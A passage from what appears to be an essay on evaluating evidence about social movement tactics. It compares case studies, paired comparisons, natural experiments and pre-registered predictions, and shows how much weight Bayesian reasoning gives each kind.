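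His caution was justified. The post reports 12 cases of mass mobilisation, but its table shows only 10. A bigger problem is its definition of success, which requires a change in the behaviour or beliefs of more than a quarter of the population. That rules out the Fabians, the Mont Pelerin Society and the Federalist Society, which mainly influenced elites. As ChatGPT coded them, seven of the ten examples with mass mobilisation succeeded, compared with two of the six without it. If those three societies count as successes, the second figure becomes five of six, and the examples without mass mobilisation have the higher success rate.

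A paired comparison looks at cases that are alike in most ways but differ in tactics or results. Sarah Soule and Susan Olzak compared American states that voted on whether to ratify the same text, the Equal Rights Amendment, between 1972 and 1982. Harris reports that sympathetic politicians seem to have made little difference except where campaigning organisations were also present. Even good comparisons may not apply elsewhere. When Giugni studied three movements in three countries, the factors associated with success varied by movement and country.

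Larger samples help, but causes can still be hard to separate. Among the 53 protest groups that William Gamson studied, 6 per cent of those trying to displace their opponents won new benefits for their supporters, compared with 68 per cent of the rest. Harris infers that groups should avoid trying to displace anyone. But people resist harder when a group wants to remove them from power, so these groups might have done badly whatever tactics they used.

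Natural experiments deal with this better, because something unrelated to the movement determines who is exposed to it. Rain affected how many people attended Tea Party rallies in different places, and the gradual spread of Globo's signal affected when different parts of Brazil could watch its soap operas. But natural experiments like these can't show whether it is worth founding a university centre that takes thirty years to have an effect.

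Researchers can also write down their predictions before they look at the evidence. JamesÖz says that Social Change Lab does this for all its experiments and polls, and recommends that reviewers decide in advance which studies will count. Historians could do the same by stating what they would expect to find in the next case study if a theory is right, then reporting every failed prediction. The Sentience Institute's studies similarly test earlier findings, but Harris says they do not formally set out their hypotheses.

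### How much weight each kind of evidence deserves

Suppose a campaigner thinks there is an even chance that a tactic works, and reads about one movement that used it and won. If such a win is one and a half times as likely when the tactic works as when it doesn't, the campaigner's confidence should rise from 50 to 60 per cent. If the case became famous only because the movement won, their confidence should rise less or not at all. A single case is more useful for suggesting ideas, or for disproving a claim that something always or never happens.

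Five independent cases of the same strength would raise the campaigner's confidence to about 88 per cent. Real cases are rarely independent, because movements copy each other and researchers often rely on the same books. A repeated pattern is therefore good evidence only if someone has also looked for failures, and if the past movements resemble the new one in ways that affect whether the tactic works.

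A well-run experiment can justify more confidence than historical cases can, but only about the question it tested. The experiments on radical flanks, for example, can't show how a radical group would affect a movement over ten years, so campaigners still have to use history for that question.
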